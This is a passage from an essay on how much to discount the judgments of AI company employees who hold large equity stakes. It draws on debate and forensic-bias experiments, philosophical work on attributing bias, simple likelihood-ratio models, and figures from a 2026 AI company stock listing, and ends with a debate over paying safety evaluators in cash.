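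The researchers also raised the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros on randomly chosen questions. If the debaters had been exaggerating on purpose, a larger prize should have made them more honest. It had no detectable effect on their answers about the facts. The estimated gap in their predictions about who would win elsewhere fell from 9 points to 5, but a fall that large could be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that the bias survives a tenfold increase in incentives. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because under the scoring rule a debater who deliberately adds 3.5 points to her real opinion loses, on average, about 6 cents of a 50-euro prize. The prizes were large enough to discourage wild exaggeration, but they could hardly have stopped someone from exaggerating slightly in favour of her own side.

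Deliberately slanted answers still seem unlikely to explain the whole effect. Nobody judged the debaters on their survey responses, and they could earn nothing by seeming loyal to their side. The effect on their answers about facts also lasted into the next day, when they had no reason to keep defending a randomly assigned position.

The engineer needed to know how likely it was that her job had steered her reasoning, and she can't learn that from the average shift. An average of 3.5 points could mean that nearly every debater moved a little, or that one in ten moved by 35 points and the others did not move at all.

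Part of the shift arises because debaters spend their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side, then fail to allow for having looked harder for those arguments. Someone could make that mistake without wanting their side to be right. A communications officer who spends her days writing the case for an AI company would risk the same mistake even if she cared about neither the company nor her pay. How far to trust her depends little on whether desire or one-sided practice shifted her beliefs.

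Believing one's own case may also help in arguing it. In the tournaments, debaters whose prior beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident of it themselves, and confidence made people more persuasive. The increase in confidence was about 6 percentage points among 688 participants. Solda and colleagues found a considerably smaller effect in a written version of the experiment.

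### Professionals with a client

Employees of AI companies are mostly not advocates. According to Spamann (2024), Eigen and Listokin point out that being a party to a dispute and arguing on someone's behalf are different roles and might involve different psychological processes. A party wants the money, whereas an advocate has a job to do. Many employees are in a third position, as professionals who are supposed to give an honest assessment while working for someone who hopes for a particular answer, such as a safety researcher who tests her own company's model before its release.

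Forensic psychologists are in the same position when one side in a court case hires them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on the instrument that leaves more to the assessor's judgment.

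Of these experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary employment, because trained people were doing their usual work for what they believed was a real client. It is weaker evidence about sincere belief, because the experts were not paid for accuracy and gave their scores to the client, so some may have reported scores they privately thought too high or too low. The average difference could also arise even if many of the experts were unaffected, and Murrie and colleagues claim an allegiance effect only among some of them.

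*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe the biased judgments they give. Participants valued a company on behalf of a client who would benefit from a high or a low figure. They gave one valuation in public and another in private, where they had a clear incentive to be objective. If they had only been obliging the client, the private figure should have been closer to neutral. The two figures matched, and the researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments. A wish for consistency could explain some of the match, since people who have just defended a number may be reluctant to abandon it even in private. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that professionals with a client generally know the right answer and give a different one.

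### How large the effects are

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier experiments on people who had a motive to persuade or negotiate. The average effect in those experiments was 0.87 standard deviations. Across their own three measures it was 0.18, about a fifth as large.

To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may have been more willing to publish striking results and that laboratory researchers may have picked cases that leave a lot of room for bias. The topic certainly matters, since on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. The earlier experiments also disagree among themselves, with effects from 0.11 to 1.52, and several of them did not pay for accuracy, so their average is not a reliable guide. The debaters showed effects of about a quarter of a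 standard deviation on factual beliefs and confidence, which seem a safer starting point because that study was large and preregistered and rewarded honest answers.

An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation is modest but not trivial. At the tournaments, 15 minutes of preparing one side divided debaters' factual beliefs more than their politics did. Debaters whose political leanings matched the motion differed from the others by less than 5 points on the facts. On the charity question, politics mattered more than the assigned side. Perhaps factual beliefs are easier to change than what people care about, but the charity question came last on a hurried survey and may have been a less accurate measure.

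People who know about the bias may overestimate it. Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators at the two online tournaments, most of them experienced debaters, to predict the size of the effect. The adjudicators overestimated the gap in beliefs about the facts by about a third but were nearly right about the gap in confidence.

### Less pay and more persuasion

Sinclair's remark suggests that the more people are paid, the harder it is for them to see the other side. One of the best-known experiments in social psychology found nearly the opposite.

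In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who received $20 rated the tasks 0.4 points higher than students who had not been asked to say anything, and those who received $1 rated them 1.8 points higher.

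Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Students paid $20 knew why they had lied, but students paid $1 lacked that excuse and could feel better about what they had said by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. On this account, a high salary might protect an employee's judgment, because an engineer who is very well paid can admit to herself that she is there for the money. An engineer who turned down better pay elsewhere to work on AI safety has a stronger need to believe that the work does good.

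Each of these comparisons included only 40 students, who earned nothing for rating the tasks honestly. Festinger and Carlsmith also did not report how widely the ratings varied, so Schwardmann and colleagues could not calculate a standardized effect to compare with the others.

Later researchers usually tested the same idea by varying choice instead of pay. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, and made some of them feel they had chosen to. Those people had no excuse for what they wrote, so they should change their minds more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Those who had a choice about writing the essay had much the same attitudes afterwards as those who had little choice. But people who wrote against their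 own opinion moved towards the position they had argued, compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject.

The replication did not vary pay, so it does not directly contradict the 1959 result. But it removes much of the support for the explanation of that result. If people change their minds to excuse what they have done, those who could have refused should change them more, and the replication did not find this. The finding that writing a case for a position makes people more favourable to it still stands, and the same thing happened to the debaters. So the idea that generous pay protects judgment rests mainly on one small, old experiment. These studies offer no better evidence for the opposite idea, that people who are paid more deceive themselves more.

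### From half an hour to several years

The stakes in these experiments were a commission, part of a course grade, a consulting fee or a place in a tournament, and most participants had them for between a few minutes and a day. An employee of an AI company may hold, for years, equity worth more than everything else she owns.

The effect could be much stronger with longer exposure. The debaters' opinions moved after 15 minutes of one-sided preparation, and an employee has thousands of hours to hear, repeat and improve the case for her company. The tournaments also suggest that a bias lasts when people keep acting on it. During a debate, the differences that came from the debaters' politics shrank, but those that came from their assigned sides did not. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this was because the debaters kept arguing for their assigned sides, while many of them were arguing against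 their politics. An employee returns to her company's side every working day, and she would lose far more by changing her mind than any of the participants would have.

But the effect could also be weaker among employees than among debaters. Over several years, employees have time to encounter the best critics, see some of the company's predictions fail and talk to people who have left. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones. People may also think more carefully about a question that matters to their lives than about a debate motion they will soon forget. An employee with a very large holding in the company will almost certainly notice her conflict of interest, which might at least lead her to look for outside opinions.

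Outside the laboratory, Di Tella and colleagues, whose work Schwardmann and colleagues cite, studied the effect of a large and lasting stake on squatters, some of whom had received legal rights to their land almost at random. Those who received them became more favourable to free markets. This may be motivated reasoning, since owners have an interest in a system that protects property. But owning a home also changes what people experience, and the new owners may have learned something true about how markets treat people like them. Either explanation could apply to an employee who comes to think better of her company after five years there, and assigning jobs at random would not by itself show which was correct.

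In the mock lawsuit, the judge's award showed how far off each guess was. Experimenters have no similar way to check whether the world is better off because an AI company exists, so they can't pay people for answering correctly. The question also leaves more room for judgment, and the forensic experts diverged most where they had such room. An employee who is wrong may never find out. Researchers could still give equity to new staff by lottery and ask them about the company several years later. Until someone does, the effect of a holding worth millions could be smaller than the 3 or 4 points by which the debaters moved, or several times larger.

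## How far to discount the word of someone with a stake

When the engineer tells a friend that her company does more good than harm, he has less information than she does. She can try to remember whether she once found the argument about a careless rival weak, but he hears only her conclusion. He still has to decide whether he has good reason to think she is biased and, if so, how much to discount her word.

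Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the first of these decisions. He calls a person biased if they are disposed to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions about a question. He describes four ways people conclude that someone who disagrees with them is biased.

### Four routes to "she is biased"

The easiest way to conclude that someone is biased is to start from one's own opinion. Suppose the friend thinks the company is harmful, which would mean the engineer is mistaken. She is intelligent, knows the evidence and hasn't made a careless slip, so he decides that bias must explain her mistake. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including those who know far more than they do, and never have to change their minds.

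Sometimes the evidence is so strong that only one answer is reasonable. Ballantyne borrows an example from Peter van Inwagen, who points out that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, apparently sincere and familiar with photographs of the Earth from space. Since they have conclusive evidence that the Earth is round and still deny it, something must be wrong with how they respond to that evidence. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but thinks people seldom have such evidence in the disagreements they care about. The friend doesn't have it about the engineer's company.

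The philosopher Richard Fumerton believes that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this gives him a more neutral view of philosophy and politics, so he can partly discount their disagreement. Ballantyne objects that nearly everyone is inclined to judge themselves this way, because of what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. People look for their own biases by introspection, which usually can't detect them, but judge others by their behaviour. In some experiments, participants read or heard other people's reports of what they were thinking and believed the reports, but still considered those people more biased than themselves. The friend's feeling that he is being fair is therefore poor evidence that the engineer is the biased one.

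Arguing from a known cause of bias is more promising. In an example from David Christensen, you are at a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents generally can't judge their children's playing impartially. People who say that an employee "would think so" are making the same kind of argument. This kind of argument suits the friend's purpose best, since he can use it before he has formed any opinion of the company.

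### Looking for reasons to trust her

People often forget that this argument works only if the listener has reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgments on the question and that it applies to this person. The listener must also know of no "enlightening" factor, Ballantyne's term for anything that would counteract the bias. Suppose Aksel's father is a professional judge of music contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. The listener can then no longer conclude that he is biased just from knowing that he is the father.

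A listener could meet this condition just by never asking what the father does for a living. Ballantyne thinks people tend to look for what might have biased their opponents and not for what might have protected them from bias, so he also requires the listener to have searched adequately. The friend could ask the engineer whether she reached her view before the company approached her or has contradicted her employer on other questions. If either is true, her salary is a weaker reason to think her biased.

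Professional training may protect people from bias less than the example of the music judge suggests, since the forensic psychologists' scores tended to favour the side they believed had hired them. So the friend shouldn't assume that the engineer's scientific training keeps her impartial about her own company.

The friend could also be wrong about how much a stake biases people. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people overestimated how biased others were, much as the debate adjudicators overestimated how much taking a side affected factual beliefs. If the friend works for a rival, or has built a reputation on criticizing AI companies, he has a similar stake, and the same argument gives him reason to discount his own opinion.

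Ballantyne concludes that good grounds for attributing bias are rarer than people suppose, although he counts Aksel's father as an easy case. The engineer's case is harder, even though her stake is clear. Everyone has seen how parents judge their children, but the evidence about how employees judge their company's effect on the world comes by analogy from other settings. Even where the argument succeeds, the friend has a reason to trust her report less but does not learn how much less.

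### What an endorsement is worth

A simple model shows what the size of the discount depends on. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone asks an employee whether her company is net positive compared with a stated alternative. With probability b, her stake determines her answer, and she endorses the company whether or not it is net positive. Otherwise she reports her honest judgment, which is correct with probability a. The calculation is the same whether or not she sincerely believes an answer determined by her stake.

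If the company is net positive, the probability that she endorses it is b + (1 − b)a. If it is not, she endorses it only when her stake settles the answer or her honest judgment is wrong, which has probability b + (1 − b)(1 − a). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio of her endorsement, meaning how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

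[b + (1 − b)a] / [b + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

The friend multiplies his odds that the company is net positive by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave his opinion unchanged. The table assumes that he starts from even odds and that an honest judgment is right 80 percent of the time.

| Chance that the stake settles the answer (b) | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Confidence after an endorsement | Confidence after a dissent |
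|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% | 20% |

As b approaches 1, an endorsement becomes almost no evidence for the company, but it never counts against it. The probability of an endorsement is higher by (1 − b)(2a − 1) when the company is net positive than when it isn't, and that difference can't be negative if honest judgments are right at least half the time. So the friend is wrong to become more suspicious of the company when he hears her praise it, unless he has reason to think that harmful companies get more praise from their staff than good ones do. That could happen if managers with something to hide pressed employees harder to defend the company, but her salary isn't evidence of such pressure, because good companies pay salaries too.

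A biased person can still be as useful as an unbiased one who knows less. An employee who is right 80 percent of the time when honest, but has an even chance of endorsing the claim regardless of their own judgment, gives the same ratio of 1.5 as someone with no stake who is right 60 percent of the time.

The evidence allows a wide range of values for b. The debaters' factual beliefs moved by about 3.5 percentage points on average. A stake could produce that shift by making 7 percent of people certain when they would otherwise have averaged 50 percent confidence. With b at 0.07, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises the friend's confidence from 50 percent to 76 percent, almost as much as if the employee had no stake.

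Drug research suggests a much larger discount. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good, company sponsorship would have removed about 87 percent of the unfavourable conclusions. With b at 0.87, an endorsement raises the friend's confidence only to 52 percent. But the figure could greatly overstate how often a sponsor changed a researcher's mind, because the companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, or unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

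### Statements against interest

The last column of the table stays at 20 percent because the stake in this model produces only endorsements. An employee who says that her company is not net positive must be giving her honest judgment. She dissents with probability (1 − b)a if the company is not net positive and (1 − b)(1 − a) if it is. The (1 − b) cancels, so a dissent is a/(1 − a) times as probable if the company is not net positive. When honest judgments are right 80 percent of the time, this ratio is 4 whatever b is.

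This explains why people give special weight to a statement against interest, a claim that the speaker stands to lose by making. In *Making Sense of Science*, Dean observes that surgeons often recommend an operation to men with prostate cancer, while radiologists often recommend radiation. A patient learns more from a surgeon who recommends radiation than from one who recommends surgery.

In the model, when b is 0.5, a single dissent outweighs three endorsements. Suppose the friend asks ten employees whose biases and honest judgments are independent, and seven endorse the company while three dissent. Together, the endorsements favour the company by about 17 to 1, but the dissents count against it by 64 to 1, so he should end up only about 21 percent confident that it is net positive. On these assumptions, he should expect nine endorsements if the company is net positive and six if it isn't,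 and seven is closer to what he should expect if it isn't.

A dissenter can be honest and still be wrong. The ratio of 4 assumes that she is right 80 percent of the time, and a junior employee who has seen little of the company may be right much less often.

The result also depends on nobody gaining by dissenting. An employee might criticize the company to get attention, to please a new employer or to settle a grudge. Suppose 5 percent of employees would dissent whatever the truth. If b is 0.5, the ratio for a dissent falls from 4 to 2.9. If b is 0.9, it falls to 1.5, because honest dissents are then so rare that most dissents come from people who would have dissented anyway. So when nearly everyone has a reason to praise the company, the friend should check carefully what a dissenter stood to gain.

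How much someone risks by making a claim depends on the claim and the speaker. An employee who criticizes her company by name while still working there usually risks more than one who has already accepted a job with a competitor. An alarming statement about AI is not necessarily against a company's interest, since some critics argue that warnings of danger are good for business.

### When ten colleagues agree

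Weak evidence can add up. If ten employees endorse the company and b is 0.5 for each of them, their endorsements together multiply the friend's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, provided that each employee's bias and honest judgment are independent of the others'. That would take the friend from 50 percent to more than 98 percent.

But colleagues may share a bias. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one shared bias makes all ten endorse the company whatever the truth, and that otherwise all ten give independent, honest judgments. The ratio for ten endorsements is now

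[0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰] / [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰]

which is about 1.1, and the friend's confidence rises only to about 53 percent.

On these assumptions, ten endorsements are weaker evidence than one, which would have a ratio of 1.5. Ten honest people who are each right 80 percent of the time would all endorse a net positive company only about 11 percent of the time, so complete agreement suggests that the shared bias produced it. If nine had endorsed the company and one had dissented, the friend would know that the bias had not determined everyone's answer, and the nine endorsements would be much more convincing. Real biases are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared, so the ratio for ten endorsements could be almost anywhere between 1.1 and 58.

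A person's opinion can add no evidence even when they have no stake in it. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs. Goldman proves that the same can be true of people who follow the guru only some of the time. A follower who agrees with him 40 percent of the time adds nothing if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

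A colleague's agreement is further evidence for a claim if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman describes someone who listens to another person's reasons, thinks of objections that person had missed, and finds that they fail. An employee who has tested the argument about the careless rival in this way gives the friend a partly independent opinion. If a hundred others accepted the argument after hearing the same talk, their agreement may add almost nothing to the speaker's word.

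The friend could look for more independent opinions at another AI company. Its staff would have no reason to flatter the engineer's employer, but they might have the same stake in believing that building frontier AI does good. Goldman considers a field-wide bias more important than an individual's financial interest, partly because it is harder for outsiders to see. For example, a research community might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, and its members could then all honestly confirm one another's claims.

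### Who gets to speak

The friend can also go wrong when every employee is unbiased. Ballantyne notes that a wise juror knows an attorney will look for experts who support her side, and may discount their testimony for that reason without thinking any of them biased. Suppose a company has ten employees, all honest and right 80 percent of the time, and its press office puts forward one who thinks the company is net positive. If the company is net positive, the press office will almost certainly find such an employee. If it isn't, the chance is still 89 percent, so the endorsement has a ratio of about 1.1 instead of 4. A reporter who looks for one critic among the same ten employees gets equally weak evidence against the company.

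A speaker who knows that listeners are suspicious may also try to sound impartial. Thordal-Le Quement analyses a model in which someone consults experts one after another, at a cost, without knowing which of them are biased. The biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage her from asking anyone else, and she can end up worse off when more experts are available. A company spokesman might similarly admit a few small faults to make his praise more believable. This is less of a concern with the engineer, who believes what she says and isn't trying to allay her friend's suspicions.

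### Arguments that need no trust

The friend doesn't always have to rely on the engineer's word, because she can give him her argument about the less careful rival. If he can confirm its premises and see that they support its conclusion, her salary no longer matters, since anyone could have given him the same argument. Goldman calls this direct justification, as opposed to inferring from the way someone argues that she probably knows more than her opponent.

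The friend can usually check only part of the argument. Goldman distinguishes claims that an outsider can assess from those that require expertise, and claims that require inside knowledge pose the same difficulty. The friend can look up when the rival released its models and what it published about their safety, but he probably can't verify that the engineer's colleagues would otherwise have gone to work for that rival, or that her company's safety reviews change its decisions. Where the argument depends on claims like these, he is relying on her word again and should discount it accordingly.

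If he can't follow the details, he could watch her debate a critic. Goldman suggests that when one side answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence that the first side has more expertise, though he warns that polish and quick replies can mislead. They are especially likely to mislead when one speaker defends her position for a living. Goldman thinks track records may be better evidence. An outsider who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether an astronomer's prediction came true. The engineer's main claim can't be checked this way, but she may have predicted how her company would behave under commercial pressure, and her friend can check whether she was right.

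An argument can mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in it is true. *Strategic Argumentation* studies experts who can't lie but can choose what to disclose, such as a journalist who omits unfavourable information about his favourite candidate. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. The chart could be accurate and still omit a furnace that costs even less. An employee who compares her company only with the worst firm that might have replaced it could mislead her friend in the same way without meaning to.

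*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a listener can learn the truth from people who want to influence him and have verifiable information to give. If he is sophisticated and well informed enough, he may need only one of them. Suppose a company has a safety grade from 1 to 5, which it can publish or withhold but can't forge. A company with a 5 will publish it. The listener will then assume that any company that stays silent has a 4 at best, so a company with a 4 will publish too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. The listener learns every grade, but only if he knows that the grade exists and treats silence as bad news.

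Goldman's novice can't assess the evidence himself and has to decide whom to trust. Goldman says that if the novice knows one expert is biased, has no evidence that her rival is, and has nothing else to go on, he should trust the rival more. Milgrom and Roberts's listener can verify whatever people show him, so he can learn even from someone he distrusts. Knowing her interests also helps him, because they suggest what she would leave out. The engineer's friend is in both positions, since he can check some of her claims and must take others on trust.

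People are often not suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could disclose or withhold private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many recipients were too trusting about what they had not been shown unless they received repeated feedback. Someone judging whether an AI company is net positive gets no such feedback.

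Being able to withhold results can also hurt the company. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who announces one test but can secretly run more and publish only the results it likes. If the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could run, and the sender could gain by choosing among the results, the sender persuades people less effectively than if it could commit to the announced test alone. An honest company therefore has a reason to let outsiders verify how many tests it ran.

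The friend can partly make up for his lack of knowledge by listening to someone whose interests oppose the engineer's. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties can inform an unsophisticated listener when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to disclose what the other would rather hide. Without that opposition, competition is not generally enough. A critic of the company can therefore be useful even if he has a stake of his own, but he can disclose only what he knows, and he may know nothing about the company's unpublished test results.

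It would be better to find a knowledgeable adviser who has no stake. *Biased advice*, a study of how laypeople use advice, found that having an unbiased adviser affected their performance more than anything else, though they were poor judges of when they needed one. Telling them about an adviser's conflict of interest could hurt them when the advice wasn't actually biased, which is a reason not to discount the engineer's word too heavily. But Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do if every available expert may be biased, and suggests that they are often in this situation. The friend may well be in it too, since many of the people who know most about the engineer's company work there, used to work there or compete with it.

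## The money that AI company employees have at stake

The engineer's friend knows that she has a stake in her company, but he probably has little idea how large it is. Until recently, few outsiders knew how much equity employees held at any of these companies. Then Anthropic filed for a public listing in October 2026 and had to disclose how much equity it had promised its staff.

### What the staff own

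Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), options on 1.77 billion shares were outstanding at the end of September. Another 1.03 billion shares were due as restricted stock units, which become shares once employees meet certain conditions. At $83 each, the shares in both groups would be worth about $232 billion, or $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

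Option holders must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which lowers the $44 million average by only about $1 million. But few employees hold close to that average, because early hires own far more than recent ones. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 96 percent hold more than $1 million. If Hill is right, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower value for the company, which explains some of the gap. Both firms used models because the filing does not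 disclose what individual employees own.

Salaries are small compared with equity. A May 2024 advertisement for an administrative job offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus equity, which then rose sharply in value. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, so $100,000 of stock at that price was worth almost $1.5 million at the listing price.

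Much of this wealth still depends on employees staying at the company. Most of the stock units vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), and holders had not yet met the service condition for the outstanding units on the day of the listing. At $83 a share, those units were worth about $85 billion. Holders also stood to gain $119 billion from their options at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested.

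Employees can't sell everything at once even after their shares vest. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its results in early 2027. After that, most of them must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. They can't change their plans and sell the day after they learn something alarming about the company.

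Comparable figures for staff at other AI companies are harder to find. Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, as Anthropic did in April 2026, when some holders sold shares at $25.91. The other three AI businesses belong to much larger companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, the listing reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of its some 22,000 workers. Many of those workers build rockets and satellites, so we can infer little about xAI's own staff from this figure.

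Google DeepMind pays its researchers partly in Google stock. habryka and TurnTrout, who write under those names, discuss a DeepMind offer in which the shares would vest monthly over about four years. Meta has also spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* reported that Anthropic was said to pay more than its rivals, including OpenAI, but gave no typical figures for any of them.

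### How a payment could shape a belief

As long as an engineer at an AI company keeps coming to work, her pay doesn't depend on what she thinks of the company. The money starts to matter when she considers acting on a doubt, because resigning or arguing for a slower release could cost her money. She could avoid that loss by ignoring her conscience, or by never coming to doubt the company.

The parts of her pay would influence her in different ways, because they depend on different events.

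| Part of her pay | Cost to her of resigning | Cost to her if the share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Future salary, less whatever she earns elsewhere | None, unless the company cuts jobs or pay |
| Unvested shares | All of them | Half their value |
| Vested shares she still owns | Usually none | Half their value |
| Money from shares she has sold | None | None |

Suppose she has $6 million in vested shares and $4 million in shares that will vest over the next two years. Resigning today would cost her the $4 million, which gives her a strong reason to want to believe that she can stay with a clear conscience. The $6 million makes resigning easier, because she keeps it either way and can afford to be out of work. A listing makes resigning easier still, because she can begin selling her vested shares. Palazzolo asks whether Anthropic's listing will lead staff to leave.

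A rival might also replace the shares she would lose. The Next Web describes researchers moving constantly among the leading companies, with Google losing Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in June 2026, and several of Meta's prize recruits later leaving for OpenAI. People whom rivals want to hire may lose little money by deciding that their own employer is worse than the others. They would lose far more by deciding that nobody should be building frontier AI, since they could not then work for any of the rivals in good conscience. So money probably gives them a stronger reason to keep believing that this kind of work is good than to keep believing that one company does it best.

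The engineer's $10 million in shares gives her a financial reason to care about what the company does, whether or not she stays. Anthropic has told investors that pursuing its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities and hurt shareholder value in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Employees who own shares would bear part of that loss. If the engineer's company postponed a model and its shares fell by 5 percent, she would lose $500,000.

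But one engineer rarely decides whether to postpone a model. If her objections had a 1 percent chance of causing the delay, raising them would cost her $5,000 on average, far less than resigning would. An executive with $1 billion in shares and a 20 percent chance of causing the same delay would lose $10 million on average by arguing for it. Equity therefore gives leaders a much stronger financial reason than engineers to oppose a delay, even if both care equally about their money.

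Most changes in the share price have nothing to do with any one employee. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), closed at $88.30 on the second. Between that opening and that close, a holding worth $10 million at the listing price would have fallen in value by about $2.8 million. The connection between an employee's work and her wealth is weaker still at Google, whose stock also depends on advertising. One commenter on the dialogue between habryka and TurnTrout thought the incentive at Google was too diffuse to worry about.

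An executive who works on safety at Google said that they basically never consider how their ordinary work might affect the share price, but that they are very careful when speaking in public, because a blunder could hurt the stock and no talk could be good enough to help it. This suggests that people can be fully aware that equity affects what they say. It is harder for them to know whether it also affects their private judgment.

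The engineer's calculation of $5,000 doesn't settle that question either, because people don't necessarily adjust their beliefs in proportion to what they expect to lose. She may prefer to think that her fortune came from something good, whether or not she could move the share price.

### Whether safety staff should be paid in cash

The conflict is most serious for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2024 Adam Scholl, a critic of the AI companies' approach to safety, pointed out that nearly all AI company staff, including these evaluators, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if their employers stopped building and releasing new models, so almost everyone responsible for warning of danger would risk losing a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash.

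Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with the strongest objection he knew of, though he did not endorse it. If evaluators own as much equity as everyone else, raising an alarm costs them money, so others have more reason to believe they are sincere. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own. Greenblatt said an important question is whether evaluators are likely to stay silent or the rest of the company is likely to ignore them. On balance, he agreed with Scholl that the companies should pay evaluators in cash.

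The objection is weaker than it appears. In the simple model of endorsements and dissents, a stake made dissent rarer but no more credible. The prospect of a personal loss adds credibility only if it deters unjustified alarms more than justified ones.

As a made-up example, suppose that owning equity deters half of evaluators' justified alarms and three-quarters of their unjustified ones. If evaluators paid in cash raise the alarm on 80 percent of unsafe models and 20 percent of safe ones, evaluators who own shares raise it on 40 percent of unsafe models and 5 percent of safe ones. An alarm from a shareholder is then stronger evidence that a model is unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 4. But shareholders stay silent about 60 percent of unsafe models, compared with 20 percent for evaluators paid in cash. If a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe to begin with, the chance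 that it is unsafe is 20 percent when an evaluator paid in cash stays silent and 39 percent when a shareholder does. Where a model goes ahead unless someone objects, missing most of the unsafe ones is a serious drawback, even if the alarms are more convincing.

One practical difficulty with Scholl's proposal is its cost. In the debate that followed, one participant estimated that a mid-level researcher at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand such people would take about $600 million a year in cash. Others answered that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. Cost is also a less convincing excuse now, at least for Anthropic, which held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's filing.

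Deciding who counts as an evaluator may be harder. Executives can overrule a safety team, and they usually own the most equity. A company would also have to decide how much cash is fair. Anyone who took cash instead of Anthropic stock in March 2025 would have missed a nearly fifteenfold rise by the listing, and if safety jobs reliably paid so much less, some good researchers would choose other work.

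Anthropic applies a version of Scholl's principle at the top of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. That makes it harder to argue that financial interests don't matter to such decisions. On thezvi's reading, though, the founders and employees, who own a great deal of equity, can together overrule the trust.

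### Accepting the conflict and trying to limit it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, decided to accept equity for the time being when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and that it could distort an employee's judgment or give an employee who judges correctly a selfish reason to act against that judgment. He added that paying him only in cash would not have removed the problem, because he might still avoid making trouble to protect his salary.

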